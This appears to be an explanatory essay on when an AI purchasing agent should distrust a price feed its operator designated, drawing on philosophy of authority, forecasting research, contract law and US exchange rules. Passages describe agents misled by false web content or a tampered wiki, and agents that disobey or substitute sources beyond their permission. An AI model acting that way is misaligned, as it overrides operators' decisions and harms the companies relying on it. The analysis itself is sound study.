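# When an AI agent should distrust a data source it was told to rely on

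## What the problem is and the choices an agent has

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task for someone by taking actions as well as writing text. Companies use agents to buy goods, move money and run equipment. The company that deploys an agent, called its operator, often tells it to get a fact it needs from only one designated source, such as a price feed, a database, a sensor or another program. Sooner or later, that source will produce a value that looks wrong, and the agent will have to decide whether to act on it.

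Suppose a food manufacturer uses an agent to buy refined sunflower oil. The agent reads the price from a single feed. It is allowed to order 400 tonnes this month if the price drops below $900 a tonne. The supplier charges the market price on the day of the order, which the agent learns only from the invoice. For weeks the feed has shown about $1,000. On a Tuesday morning it shows $850, 15% below the last reading. The condition for buying is met if oil really costs $850.

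### How the price reaches the agent

A language model needs a tool to look up a price. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the model can call to perform a specific task. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a note on what each one does. To call a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The tool's response appears in the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again with that response in view. This cycle repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

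The purchasing agent has two tools. One reads the data feed, a stream of values that a publisher updates at intervals for other programs to read. The other places orders. Reading a price changes nothing outside the program, but an order commits the company to spending several hundred thousand dollars. OpenAI asks for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

Nothing in this cycle checks the price. The figure arrives as text and looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that agents often carry corrupted tool data into their answers without warning anyone.

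Operators still have good reasons to name one source. If the agent buys on the feed's price, the manufacturer can show an auditor where the figure came from, and its contract with the publisher may settle who pays for an error. A single source also keeps the manufacturer's agents consistent with each other. It may well run a second agent that keeps the budget and a third that sets the price of its mayonnaise, and if each looked up the price of oil separately, the budget might not match the invoices.

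The operator may also want to protect itself from the agent's own mistakes. A model's knowledge of oil prices comes from training text that may be a year old, and a model that searches the web can pick the wrong grade of oil or believe a false offer. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes an agent with orders to buy airline tickets that reads on a website that tickets are 10% cheaper there and sends its money to the site's owner. The attack needs no hidden command because the false claim is enough to mislead the agent. Restricting the agent to a single feed prevents websites from misleading it this way, but also makes the feed a better target.

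The operator doesn't have to explain any of this to the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells them to give operators the benefit of the doubt when instructions come without reasons, but less of it the more harm an instruction could do. Its example is an airline that tells its customer-service agent not to discuss the weather, perhaps to avoid appearing to predict delays. An instruction to use one price feed is much less puzzling than that one, even without a stated reason.

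### Five explanations for one reading

The data may be stale. Perhaps the feed's server restarted overnight and loaded a saved file from the spring, when oil cost $850. The agent would then see an old timestamp, if the feed supplies timestamps, and the same $850 repeated without the small movements of a live market. Alternatively, the earlier price may be the stale one. If the feed froze at $1,000 ten days ago while the market fell, then $850 is the first correct figure in ten days, and it looks low only because the reference value, the earlier price, is out of date.

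Someone at the publisher may have made a mistake, for instance by copying the figure from the row for crude oil, which is cheaper. If so, that product's price would look wrong while the prices listed near it looked normal, and the next update would probably bring it back to about $1,000.

Misconfiguration means that the feed follows its settings, but the settings are wrong. If a dollar buys 0.85 euros and an engineer has switched the feed from dollars to euros, the feed will show 850 for oil that still costs $1,000, and every other price in it will drop by the same 15% at the same moment. Waiting for the next update would fix a copying mistake, but it won't help here because the feed will keep showing euros until someone changes the setting back.

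Stale data, mistakes and misconfiguration are faults, which make the output wrong without anyone intending it. A source is compromised when its output is wrong because of tampering. An intruder might change the number inside the publisher's system. A trader might instead sell a few tonnes very cheaply on the market that the feed measures, so that the feed accurately reports a rigged price. The obvious suspect is anyone who wants to sell 400 tonnes of oil. Tampering has no typical appearance, because an attacker who knows what the agent checks can choose a value that passes. An attacker who knew about the $900 limit would have little reason to go as low as $850, because $895 would trigger the same order and attract less notice.

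The price could also be correct. A record harvest or the end of an export tax may have brought oil down to $850. Other sellers would soon quote similar prices, reporters would explain the drop, and the price would stay down. But the agent might see none of this in the first few minutes, because a fast feed can show a price change before the news is published.

On Tuesday morning, the reading by itself fits all five explanations. The timestamp, the other products in the feed, the next update and other sellers' prices would help to tell them apart, but an agent with access to one feed cannot see those other prices. How likely each explanation is also depends on how often this feed fails compared with how often oil really falls by 15%.

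### What the agent can do

The simplest choice is to follow the feed and order 400 tonnes. The agent can also place the order and tell the purchasing manager that the price fell 15% between two readings. When instructions inside a tool's output are doubtful but carry no serious risk, OpenAI similarly recommends going ahead on a best guess and stating the assumption prominently. A warning sent with the order is only useful if somebody can still stop the delivery.

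An override is any decision not to act on the source's current output. One form is a hold, in which the agent either pauses or keeps using the last accepted value until someone or something settles the doubt. For the oil buyer, both options have the same result, since it would not buy at $1,000 anyway. They differ for an agent that must trade every day, because using the last accepted value would mean trading at yesterday's price. A hold often includes a question to a human, who may be slow to answer. Anthropic tells its models to assume that the operator is not in the conversation live unless the context indicates otherwise.

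An agent can also override a source by substitution, acting instead on a value from a backup source, either a second feed, another seller's quotation, or its own estimate. If the backup price is $990 it buys nothing, and if it is $860 it buys. Substitution requires permission, which waiting may not. The 2025 *Model Spec* requires an agent to stay within the scope of action it has agreed with the user, even when going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, so an agent told to use one feed would have to ask before using another.

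Finally, the agent can act now and undo the action later, by ordering the oil and cancelling if the price turns out to be false. This is not an override, because the agent has already acted on the output, and it works only while the supplier accepts cancellations. OpenAI prefers actions that the agent can easily reverse itself to those that the user would have to reverse, and suggests dry runs and backups before irreversible steps. According to Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the October 2026 version made this guidance a default that users can set aside.

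### Two ways to be wrong

The agent chooses without knowing the true price. A false alarm occurs when it overrides a correct output. A missed fault occurs when it acts on a wrong output, whether the cause was tampering or an accidental error.

| | Oil really costs $850 | Oil really costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on the reading | Correct: it buys 400 tonnes for $340,000 | Missed fault: the invoice is $400,000, for oil the company would not have bought at that price |
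| The agent holds | False alarm: the company loses a saving of up to $60,000 | Correct: it buys nothing |

Both errors appear to cost $60,000 here, but only because of the details of this example. If the order form let the agent state a maximum price of $850, a missed fault would cost almost nothing, because the supplier would reject the order. If the factory's tanks were nearly empty, a false alarm could stop production, and even a correct hold would become expensive after a few days.

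An agent can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. If it questions every fall of more than 10%, it will catch this reading if it is false, but it will also stop at every real fall of 15%. If it questions only falls of more than 20%, it will buy on Tuesday whether or not the reading is true. To reduce both errors at once, it needs information beyond the size of the fall. Substitution adds a risk that the table leaves out, because an agent can be right to reject the feed and then act on a backup price that is also wrong.

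### Doubting the data and disobeying the operator

On Tuesday, the agent might doubt that oil costs $850, and it might refuse the instruction to use the feed, but it can do either without the other. If it follows the instruction and warns that the price looks wrong, it doubts the figure but still obeys. An agent also disobeys if it has no doubts about the feed but bases its purchase on the price from a website it prefers.

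The AI companies' rules mostly cover which instructions an agent should obey. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instruction applies when instructions from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. Tool outputs rank lowest. If a web page contains a command, the model should treat the command as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow that page. Anthropic has the same rule. This ranking lets the operator choose a price feed, but it doesn't settle whether a price of $850 from that feed is correct. Anthropic's brief guidance on that question is that a model might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty.

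The 2025 *Model Spec* gives an example close to the oil buyer's situation. A user asks the model to carry out the security instructions on a company's internal wiki, but an attacker has changed them to include switching off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrative access. The model should report what it found and ask for confirmation before it changes anything. Asking is compatible with obedience because the user wanted the team's accounts to be secure and still makes the final decision. This case is easier than the oil buyer's because the wiki's instructions are obviously dangerous, while $850 is a possible price for oil.

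What counts as disobedience also depends on what the operator meant. "Take prices from this feed" rules out other feeds but does not obviously forbid a ten-minute wait, while "Buy at once whenever the feed shows less than $900" does. Most instructions do not mention a broken feed. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the October 2026 version, OpenAI says it wants its models to use good judgment where instructions leave such gaps, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. Mowshowitz reads that passage as telling the model to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. An agent that stops buying because it assumes the operator would not trust this price could cite the announcement in support and still be doing what the new version warns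 against.

### Four positions

The main answers to the oil buyer's problem come largely from fields that met it before AI agents existed.

- The agent should follow the source as instructed, because the point of naming an authority is to replace the agent's own judgment on the matter; the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of authority along these lines.
- The agent should override only when the output passes a limit that somebody fixed in advance, which is how stock exchanges decide whether to cancel a trade at a strange price.
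- The agent should stop and ask, as exchanges do when they halt trading after a sudden fall, and as OpenAI advises before costly actions when someone may have corrupted the source.
- The agent should weigh the evidence for and against the reading, as engineers do when they design systems to detect faulty sensors, and as Schlichtkrull proposes for AI agents, which would look for outside corroboration of a claim and judge how far to trust whoever made it.

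## The case for following the source as instructed

Raz developed this position for law and government in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using an arbitrator as his model. Two people who cannot agree take their dispute to an arbitrator, who hears the reasons on both sides and decides. If the loser then reconsiders the same reasons to judge whether to comply, the arbitration was pointless. Raz concluded that such a decision replaces the reasons behind it. In *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons* (2018), Gur contrasts this "pre-emption thesis" with a weighing model, in which a directive is only one more reason, though possibly a heavy one, to weigh against the others.

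On the weighing model, the feed's $850 would count for a lot with the oil buyer, but so would the weeks at $1,000 and whatever the language model has learned about harvests. On Raz's account, the agent takes $850 as the price, and those other considerations no longer bear on it.

Not every source should be followed this way. *Razian Authority and Law* (Specyal, 2012) quotes in full Raz's test, which is whether people would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by accepting the authority's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The test compares these two approaches rather than judging whether a particular directive is right. An operator who picks a feed because it is more reliable than the agent has in effect already applied the test. Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly.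 It isn't important for a purchasing agent to judge the price of oil for itself, so Raz's argument may suit the agent better than the citizens he had in mind.

Raz gives a nearly arithmetical argument for letting the source replace the agent's judgment altogether, instead of just giving the source extra weight. Suppose that over 1,000 buying decisions the feed would have led the agent wrong 10 times and the agent's own estimate would have done so 60 times, never on the same decision. The two would then have disagreed 70 times, and the feed would have been right in 60 of those cases. An agent that leans towards the feed might override it in only half of the 70. If it picks that half no better than chance, it corrects 5 errors and adds 30, so it makes 35 mistakes, compared with 10 if it had always followed the feed.

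If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding the source helps the agent only when more than half of its overrides are corrections. Raz assumed that the agent has no further information to help it choose when to override. Much of the argument about this position is over whether that assumption holds when an output looks absurd.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Raz considered whether an authority's directives might fail to bind when they are clearly wrong, and he distinguished clear mistakes from great ones. His example is a long addition of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even though the error may be tiny. A total that is off by several thousand may look ordinary, and the only way to find that error is to add up the numbers again.

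An exception for clear mistakes therefore leaves the arrangement intact, because the person relying on the sum still does not have to do it themselves. An exception for great mistakes would defeat the purpose of the authority, since the person would have to work out the right answer to know whether a mistake was great. Raz argued only that legitimate authority could be limited by clear mistakes and still do its job. He did not commit himself on whether it really is limited in this way.

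A price of minus $850 or a timestamp from next year would be a clear mistake. If the feed shows $850 when oil costs $1,000, the mistake is serious for the manufacturer but not clear to the agent, which relies on the feed to learn the price of oil.

Gur doubts that the exception can be defined so neatly. Even a competent authority will sometimes direct people to do something so gravely and manifestly wrong that they ought to refuse, and no one can list all such cases in advance. To decide whether a new case belongs on the list, people have to weigh the very reasons for and against compliance that the directive was meant to exclude. This objection is weaker for a price feed than for a statute, since an operator can foresee many of the ways a number goes wrong, but it still applies because the list will have gaps. Even so, Gur does not adopt the weighing model. People who judge each case afresh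 bring their biases to it, including a tendency to overrate themselves, and Gur thinks the law is useful partly because it limits those biases.

### Outrageous claims from experts

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory from what people should do to what they should believe. Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* quotes the epistemologist Jennifer Lackey's objection that the extended theory gives people no way to reject expert testimony that is obviously false. If a physician tells a patient to swallow 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient thinks this is mad because of their own medical knowledge, which the physician's word has supposedly replaced.

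Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann replied with a narrower version of the theory, which Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* sets out and partly defends. This version excludes a layperson's evidence only if it belongs to the expert's field and the layperson has no reason to think the expert ignored it. Grundmann compares the excluded evidence to the way objects look under a red lamp. Once a trustworthy colleague has mentioned the lamp, the fact that the objects look red is no longer evidence that they are red, and looking harder will not help. Another person's report that the colleague was lying would still count as evidence, because it does not depend on how the objects look.

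A patient whose physician prescribes 4,000 pills can notice that no one has heard of such a prescription, which suggests that other physicians would reject it. A viewer whose weather forecaster predicts a rain of potatoes can appeal to physics, and someone whose calculator shows that 2 + 2 = 5 can appeal to every school textbook. By Grundmann's count, reasons of this kind justify rejecting the claim in six out of eight outrageous examples. A patient in an isolated community who can't learn what other physicians prescribe might have to believe that the prescription is correct. Grundmann accepts that consequence because rational belief is sometimes false and absurdity is a poor guide to error. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a game-show host opens one of three doors to reveal no prize and offers the player a switch to the other closed door. About 85% of people stay put, although switching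 doubles the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

As a compromise, Lackey later suggested deferring to the expert unless one is sure the expert is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, answers that being sure is different from being likely to be right. Laypeople are often certain of falsehoods in fields they know little about, frequently because of their ignorance.

Much of the evidence against a faulty feed would pass the narrower theory's test. The oil-buying agent needs no opinion about oil to see that a timestamp is ten days old, or that every product in the feed fell by the same 15% at the same moment. But rejecting the feed because "oil doesn't fall 15% overnight" requires a judgment about the oil market, and the operator told the agent not to make those.

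The reply does rely on a premise that fits experts better than data feeds. Grundmann argues that an expert has probably already considered the layperson's evidence, so a layperson who adds it again counts it twice. A working market price does reflect what many traders know, but a thermometer reading doesn't take other evidence into account. If a freezer's thermometer reads 20 degrees and a camera shows solid ice on the shelves, an agent that considers the ice is not counting anything twice. The same is true if a price feed's server has loaded an old file, because the price doesn't reflect what traders have learned since. The argument for deferring to instruments therefore has to rest on their track record.

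### What happens when people override formulas

Psychologists have studied a version of the track-record question since the 1950s, with a person as the agent and a statistical formula as the source. Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified override in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, because whoever built it had no data on broken legs and the injury almost certainly rules out the trip.

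Meehl worried that people see "broken legs", exceptions that justify overriding a rule, too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), including a study by Leli and Filskov on diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A rule derived from one set of patients classified 83% of new cases correctly. Working from the same test results, experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly and inexperienced ones 63%. When clinicians were also shown the rule's answer, the experienced group rose to 75% and the inexperienced to 68%, but both would have done better by following the rule in every case.

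Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. By Raz's reasoning, these clinicians would do better to follow the formula. The three also thought that clinicians might outperform the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had properly tested this.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, is the largest comparison, covering 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and human judges did substantially better in only 6% to 16%. Experienced judges were still less accurate on average than the mechanical methods. Most of this work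 compares a person's predictions with a formula's, so it provides less evidence about people who see the formula's answer and can change it.

Every month, planners in manufacturing and retail use software to forecast demand with a simple statistical method, then adjust the figure for exceptional circumstances they know about, such as an upcoming supermarket promotion. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes this as the most common approach in supply-chain companies. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examines more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four such companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve it more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely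 to help than downward ones and went in the wrong direction more often, which Fildes and colleagues attribute to optimism.

These results are evidence against forbidding overrides altogether, since a ban would have reduced accuracy at three of the four companies. They also fit the broken-leg example fairly well, because a planner who knows about a promotion has a reason to make a large change to the forecast, while one who just dislikes a figure tends to make a small one. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) reported evidence of excessive adjustment in the same kind of data, and Fildes and Goodwin invited forecasters to consider what would happen if they made half as many changes.

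Size in this research means how far the planner moved the forecast, not how strange the forecast looked beforehand, so it doesn't follow that an agent should distrust large price movements. The large adjustments probably helped because planners had information that the software lacked. An oil-buying agent with one feed and a sense of unease has no such information, so it is more like the planners who made small adjustments.

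### Manifest error in English contracts

Commercial lawyers have long written contracts on the same principle. A typical clause comes from a 1996 sale of gasoline by Mobil, which led to the case *AIC Ltd v Its Testing Services (UK) Ltd*. An independent inspector was to test the cargo at the port, and the results would be "final and binding for both parties save for fraud or manifest error". Under such a clause, a buyer cannot challenge the results just because a second laboratory gets a different figure.

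The Court of Appeal gave the usual definition of manifest error in *Veba Oil Supply and Trading Gmbh v Petrotrade Inc* (2001). The error must be so obvious, and so obviously capable of affecting the result, "as to admit of no difference of opinion". A misspelt name on an inspection certificate would be obvious but would not affect the result. In a later case about a lender's certificate, *IIG Capital v Van der Merwe* (2008), the courts described a manifest error as one that is obvious or easy to demonstrate without extensive investigation. In Raz's addition sum, these tests would release the parties from a total with the missing decimal fraction but bind them to one with the hidden error of several thousand.

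In *Veba Oil*, the contract specified how the expert was to test the oil, but the expert used a different, more accurate method. The court held that the parties were entitled to the test they had agreed on, so the result did not bind them. It distinguished a mistake made while doing the assigned job from a departure from instructions, where the expert has done a different job.

That distinction helps the oil buyer. If the operator chose a feed because it gives the dollar price of refined sunflower oil, and the feed now gives the price in euros, its figures are no longer the ones the operator designated. The agent can decline to act on them without showing that they are far off. *Veba Oil* also counts against an agent that wants to substitute a better source of its own, because the expert in that case was not excused for using a new test even though it was more accurate.

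A recent court case shows how high the bar is for overturning an expert's decision. In 2021 an investor, 1890 Holdings, acquired 27% of the company that owns West Ham United, a London football club. The deal triggered a payment under the club's 99-year agreement for the use of its stadium, which led to the dispute described in Solicitors Journal's *WH Holding Limited v London Stadium LLP*. An expert interpreted the agreement and fixed the amount. The High Court found manifest error and ordered the stadium's owner to repay £3.6 million, as Bird & Bird's *Victory for West Ham* reported in 2025. On 23 February 2026 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that ruling, according to CMS's *VAR*. RPC's *Manifest error in expert determinations* notes that the expert's decision stood even though the court might have read the agreement differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal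 finds expert's determination was not manifestly in error* adds that the manifest error test applies to questions of interpretation whether or not they involve a mathematical formula.

An experienced judge who had heard full argument thought the expert was plainly wrong, and a higher court disagreed. If judges can disagree about whether an error is obvious, an agent should be wary when it feels sure that one is. *Manifesting grounds for challenge* (Hanke, 2026) considers how parties could word their contracts to avoid such disputes. An operator could likewise tell the agent what counts as a plain error, as stock exchanges do when they publish numerical thresholds for cancelling trades.

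### When a machine with the wrong model should obey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives an early formal treatment of the argument for deference, although it studies orders from a person rather than readings from a source. In its model, a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot can obey or do something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the human knows what makes an outcome good. Each action *a* has features φ(*a*), such as price and delivery time, and its value is θ · φ(*a*), where the weights θ show how much each feature matters. The human sometimes makes mistakes, and orders an action with probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(*a*)/β), so better actions are more likely and a larger β means more mistakes.

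One robot always obeys. Another estimates the weights from the orders it has received and then takes whichever action scores highest on its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the second robot's expected gain over obedience its autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the action ordered]

They prove that a robot with a correct model, using the best possible estimate, never has a negative Δ, and that it gains from its independence unless the human is perfectly rational. The more the human tends to err, the more the robot loses by obeying blindly.

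The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot missing some of those features could have a negative Δ, meaning it would have done better to obey. It also disobeyed more often than it would have with the correct model. Adding irrelevant features instead made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, and it still did better than it would have by always obeying.

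Missing features are very harmful because they can make a sound instruction look like a mistake. Suppose the food manufacturer tells its agent to buy oil from a supplier that is both more expensive and slower than a rival. If the agent's model includes only price and speed, the order looks wrong however the agent weighs the two. The agent concludes that the operator has made a mistake and buys from the rival, whose oil contains traces of peanut. The operator knew about the peanut traces, which the agent's model had no way to represent.

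Milli and colleagues also devised a way for the robot to detect that its model may be missing a feature. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. They nearly always would if the model were complete and the estimation method were right. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing a feature, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot beat the ordinary learner when features were missing and matched it when none were. Milli and colleagues ultimately want robots to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but until then they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

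An agent that doubts a price of $850 is in a similar position. It relies on its own model of the oil market, and if that model leaves out the export tax that the government abolished last night, a correct price will look like a fault. The analogy is limited because the human's errors in the human-robot model are scattered around the right answer, whereas a frozen feed repeats the same wrong one. The human also wants the robot to succeed, unlike an intruder who has taken over a price feed.

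### Plain and checkable error

Defenders of the designated source can thus allow some overrides without giving up their case. The agent may refuse a reading when it can show the error without estimating the price of oil for itself. Examples include a negative price, a currency label of euros, a product code for crude oil, and an old timestamp on a feed that should update every minute. In each case the agent should hold and report what it found, but it still may not choose another price.

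If Tuesday's reading has a fresh timestamp, the right product code and a price in dollars, the agent buys 400 tonnes, perhaps with a note to the purchasing manager. If oil really costs $1,000, the reading was wrong and the agent missed the fault. The defence is that an agent free to act on its suspicions would lose more over the years through false alarms. That depends on what each error costs, and Raz's arithmetic treats all mistakes alike. A good average doesn't help much if one missed fault could ruin the company. Grundmann responds to a similar problem with the physician by allowing that a patient whose life is at stake may need a second opinion before acting. Grundmann applies this to every dangerous prescription, including those that sound normal. An operator could likewise require a second person to approve any order above a certain sum, however ordinary the price.

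Tampering is harder to accommodate because someone who deliberately corrupts a source, as some bettors have done with the sources that settle their bets, can avoid obvious errors. The gasoline contract released both parties in case of fraud as well as manifest error, but an agent can use such an exception only if something other than the price reveals the fraud.

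## The case for fixed limits: how stock exchanges cancel erroneous trades

US stock markets publish most of their test for an erroneous trade in advance, as a table of percentages, whereas English courts decide what counts as a manifest error after a dispute has begun. In a typical case, a broker means to sell a share at $40 but types $4, and a buyer's computer accepts the offer in under a second. The seller wants the trade cancelled, the buyer wants to keep it, and someone has to decide between them while the share is still trading.

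The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), decides whether to cancel trades made away from any exchange. It follows the procedure in FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*. Exchanges have their own versions for trades on their own systems. The Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE) notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes that exchange's version as harmonised with the others.

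### The steps of Rule 11892

A FINRA officer first checks when the trade took place. The officer can review any trade in a listed share outside normal market hours (9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York), but few trades within them, because a separate system now blocks most bad prices during the day.

The exchange then compares the disputed trade's price with a reference price, normally the price of the share's last sale on any US market before the trade. The trade is "clearly erroneous" if the two prices differ by at least the percentage in this table.

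| Reference price or event | Normal hours, for shares without price bands | Outside normal hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Above $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold for $40 and someone sells it at 2 a.m. for $34. The limit for a $40 share at night is 10% from the reference price, which puts the dividing line at $36. The $34 sale is 15% below the reference price, so it is clearly erroneous. A sale at $37 would be 7.5% below and would stand.

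For a single share, the rule also lets the officer consider factors other than the percentage, including news about the company, a recent trading halt, a stock split, a system malfunction and the share's usual trading pattern. If the company had issued a profit warning at midnight, the officer could consider that and even choose a different reference price.

Officers lose that freedom once an event involves five or more securities. For twenty or more, FINRA and the exchanges can jointly pick a moment before the trouble began, use the prices at that moment as reference prices, and cancel every trade that was 30% or more away from them. The rule's stated reason is that so many trades may be in doubt that the market needs a final answer immediately.

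Two provisions apply regardless of the percentages. One covers trades made after a share's main exchange has declared a halt, because equipment failed to relay the halt properly. The other covers trades that all rest on "the same fundamentally incorrect or grossly misinterpreted issuance information", for example because traders misunderstood how many shares a company had issued. The officer must cancel those even if they span several days, unless they have already settled. In both situations FINRA knows what went wrong, so it doesn't need the size of the error as evidence. Similarly, an agent that finds a euro label on a dollar price doesn't need a large discrepancy to know that the data is wrong.

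The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of the trade. In extraordinary circumstances, the deadline moves to the start of trading on the next day. The losing party can appeal unless FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange. If related trades took place on several exchanges and one exchange has let a trade stand at about the same price and time, FINRA will generally let its own stand too.

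A broker whose own technology caused a trade outside the daytime price bands can ask for a cancellation, but it has to certify that the cause was a genuine fault in its systems. Without that requirement, any broker with a losing trade would have a reason to blame a computer. (The rule contradicts itself on what happens next: its main text rules out an appeal against these decisions, and a supplementary note allows one.)

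### The 60% decision

FINRA and the exchanges used to have much more room for judgment. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, many US shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel trades more than 60% away from a share's price at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the fall. Staff of the two US market regulators later counted more than 20,000 such trades, in over 300 securities.

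Nobody could have known that figure while trading. If a share cost $50 at 2:40, someone who then bought it at $21 kept it, but someone who bought it at $19 did not. If the second buyer had already resold it for $45, the purchase was cancelled but the sale stood, so the buyer owed a share they didn't own. A trader who expects this has good reason to stay out of a falling market, which is when sellers most need buyers.

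That September the SEC approved a trial of stricter rules. According to a later filing by FINRA (2022), their main effect was to reduce the discretion of FINRA and the exchanges to depart from the numbers in their own rulebooks. The trial also introduced uniform treatment for events involving twenty or more securities. The rules became permanent after twelve years.

The published 30% limit is harsher on bargain hunters than the 60% one. In the example, it would also cancel the purchase at $21 and every other purchase at $35 or less. But traders can look it up before they buy and predict how it will treat the person on the other side of the trade. They could not have predicted that if an officer decided after the close, however good the officer's judgment.

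A fixed limit also lets an AI agent's operator predict when the agent will stop. If the manufacturer tells its oil-buying agent to hold whenever the price moves more than 10% from the last accepted reading, the purchasing manager knows in advance that $850 will stop the order and $910 will not. The manager can also decide beforehand whether the resulting false alarms are acceptable.

### Price bands

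Cancelling a trade afterwards is a clumsy remedy, and since 2013 US markets have tried to prevent bad trades instead. The Limit Up-Limit Down plan gives each share an upper and a lower price band during normal hours:

lower band = reference price × (1 − *p*)

upper band = reference price × (1 + *p*)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, and each new value stays in place for at least 30 seconds. For shares above $3, *p* is 5% for the largest companies and 10% for most others. It is larger for cheaper shares, and for some shares it doubles near the close. A share with a reference price of $20 and a *p* of 10% can trade between $18 and $22.

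Trading centres must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands. If the market is stuck at a band for 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must pause trading in it for five minutes. The bands stop isolated mistakes, and the pause allows for the possibility that the share's value really has changed.

Because the bands follow the market, they limit how fast a price moves but not how far it can move in total. A $100 share with a 5% band could lose 3% every five minutes and fall to about $69 within an hour without touching the lower band. Similarly, an agent that compared each oil price only with the last few readings could miss a drift from $1,000 to $850 over a morning.

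For nine years the price bands and the cancellation rule overlapped, so a trade that the bands had allowed could still be canceled as clearly erroneous. FINRA and the exchanges ended most of that overlap in October 2022. A daytime trade inside the bands now stands, with a few exceptions. FINRA argued that the bands could be better protection than cancellation because they prevent erroneous trades. The *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands.

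Prevention is also the easiest part of this system for an AI agent to copy. An exchange can cancel both halves of a trade, but the oil buyer can't cancel its supplier's half.

The exceptions kept in 2022 include one for a wrong reference price, and FINRA's examples show how a limit can work as designed and still keep trading at a wrong price. In one, a company merges every ten of its shares into one. The old shares closed at $5, so a new one should be worth $50, but trading opens at $5 and the bands are set at $4.50 and $5.50. The bands are calculated correctly, but they block trades at the correct price. In another example, a share that closed at $20 on its old market opens at $0.20 on its new one because someone entered an order incorrectly.

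In such cases an officer may replace the reference price with a theoretical value ($50 in the first example, $20 in the second) and cancel trades too far from it. The officer can do this because the terms of the merger, or the previous day's close on another market, are available. An oil buyer whose only feed has frozen at $1,000 has no such value, and a band around the frozen price would reject a correct price of $850.

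### Overnight trading

Until December 2026 the bands applied only during normal hours. Major US exchanges planned to start overnight trading on the evening of Sunday 6 December, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), and they expected a new set of bands to take effect the same day. The SEC approved those bands in August, in SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and have two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m.:

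lower band = 80% of the lower reference price

upper band = 120% of the higher reference price

Suppose a share closes at $40, the company then reports excellent profits, and by 7:45 p.m. the share is selling for $48. The overnight bands are $32 and $57.60. If the closing price were the only reference, the upper band would be $48, and the share could not rise further until morning. Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges' joint proposal, explains that the bands use two reference prices because a closing price can be stale by the time the night session starts. The bands widen when the two prices differ. The exchanges chose to tolerate more bad trades in that situation to avoid blocking good ones.

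For shares that close at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price, so a share with both reference prices at $5 gets bands at $2 and $8.

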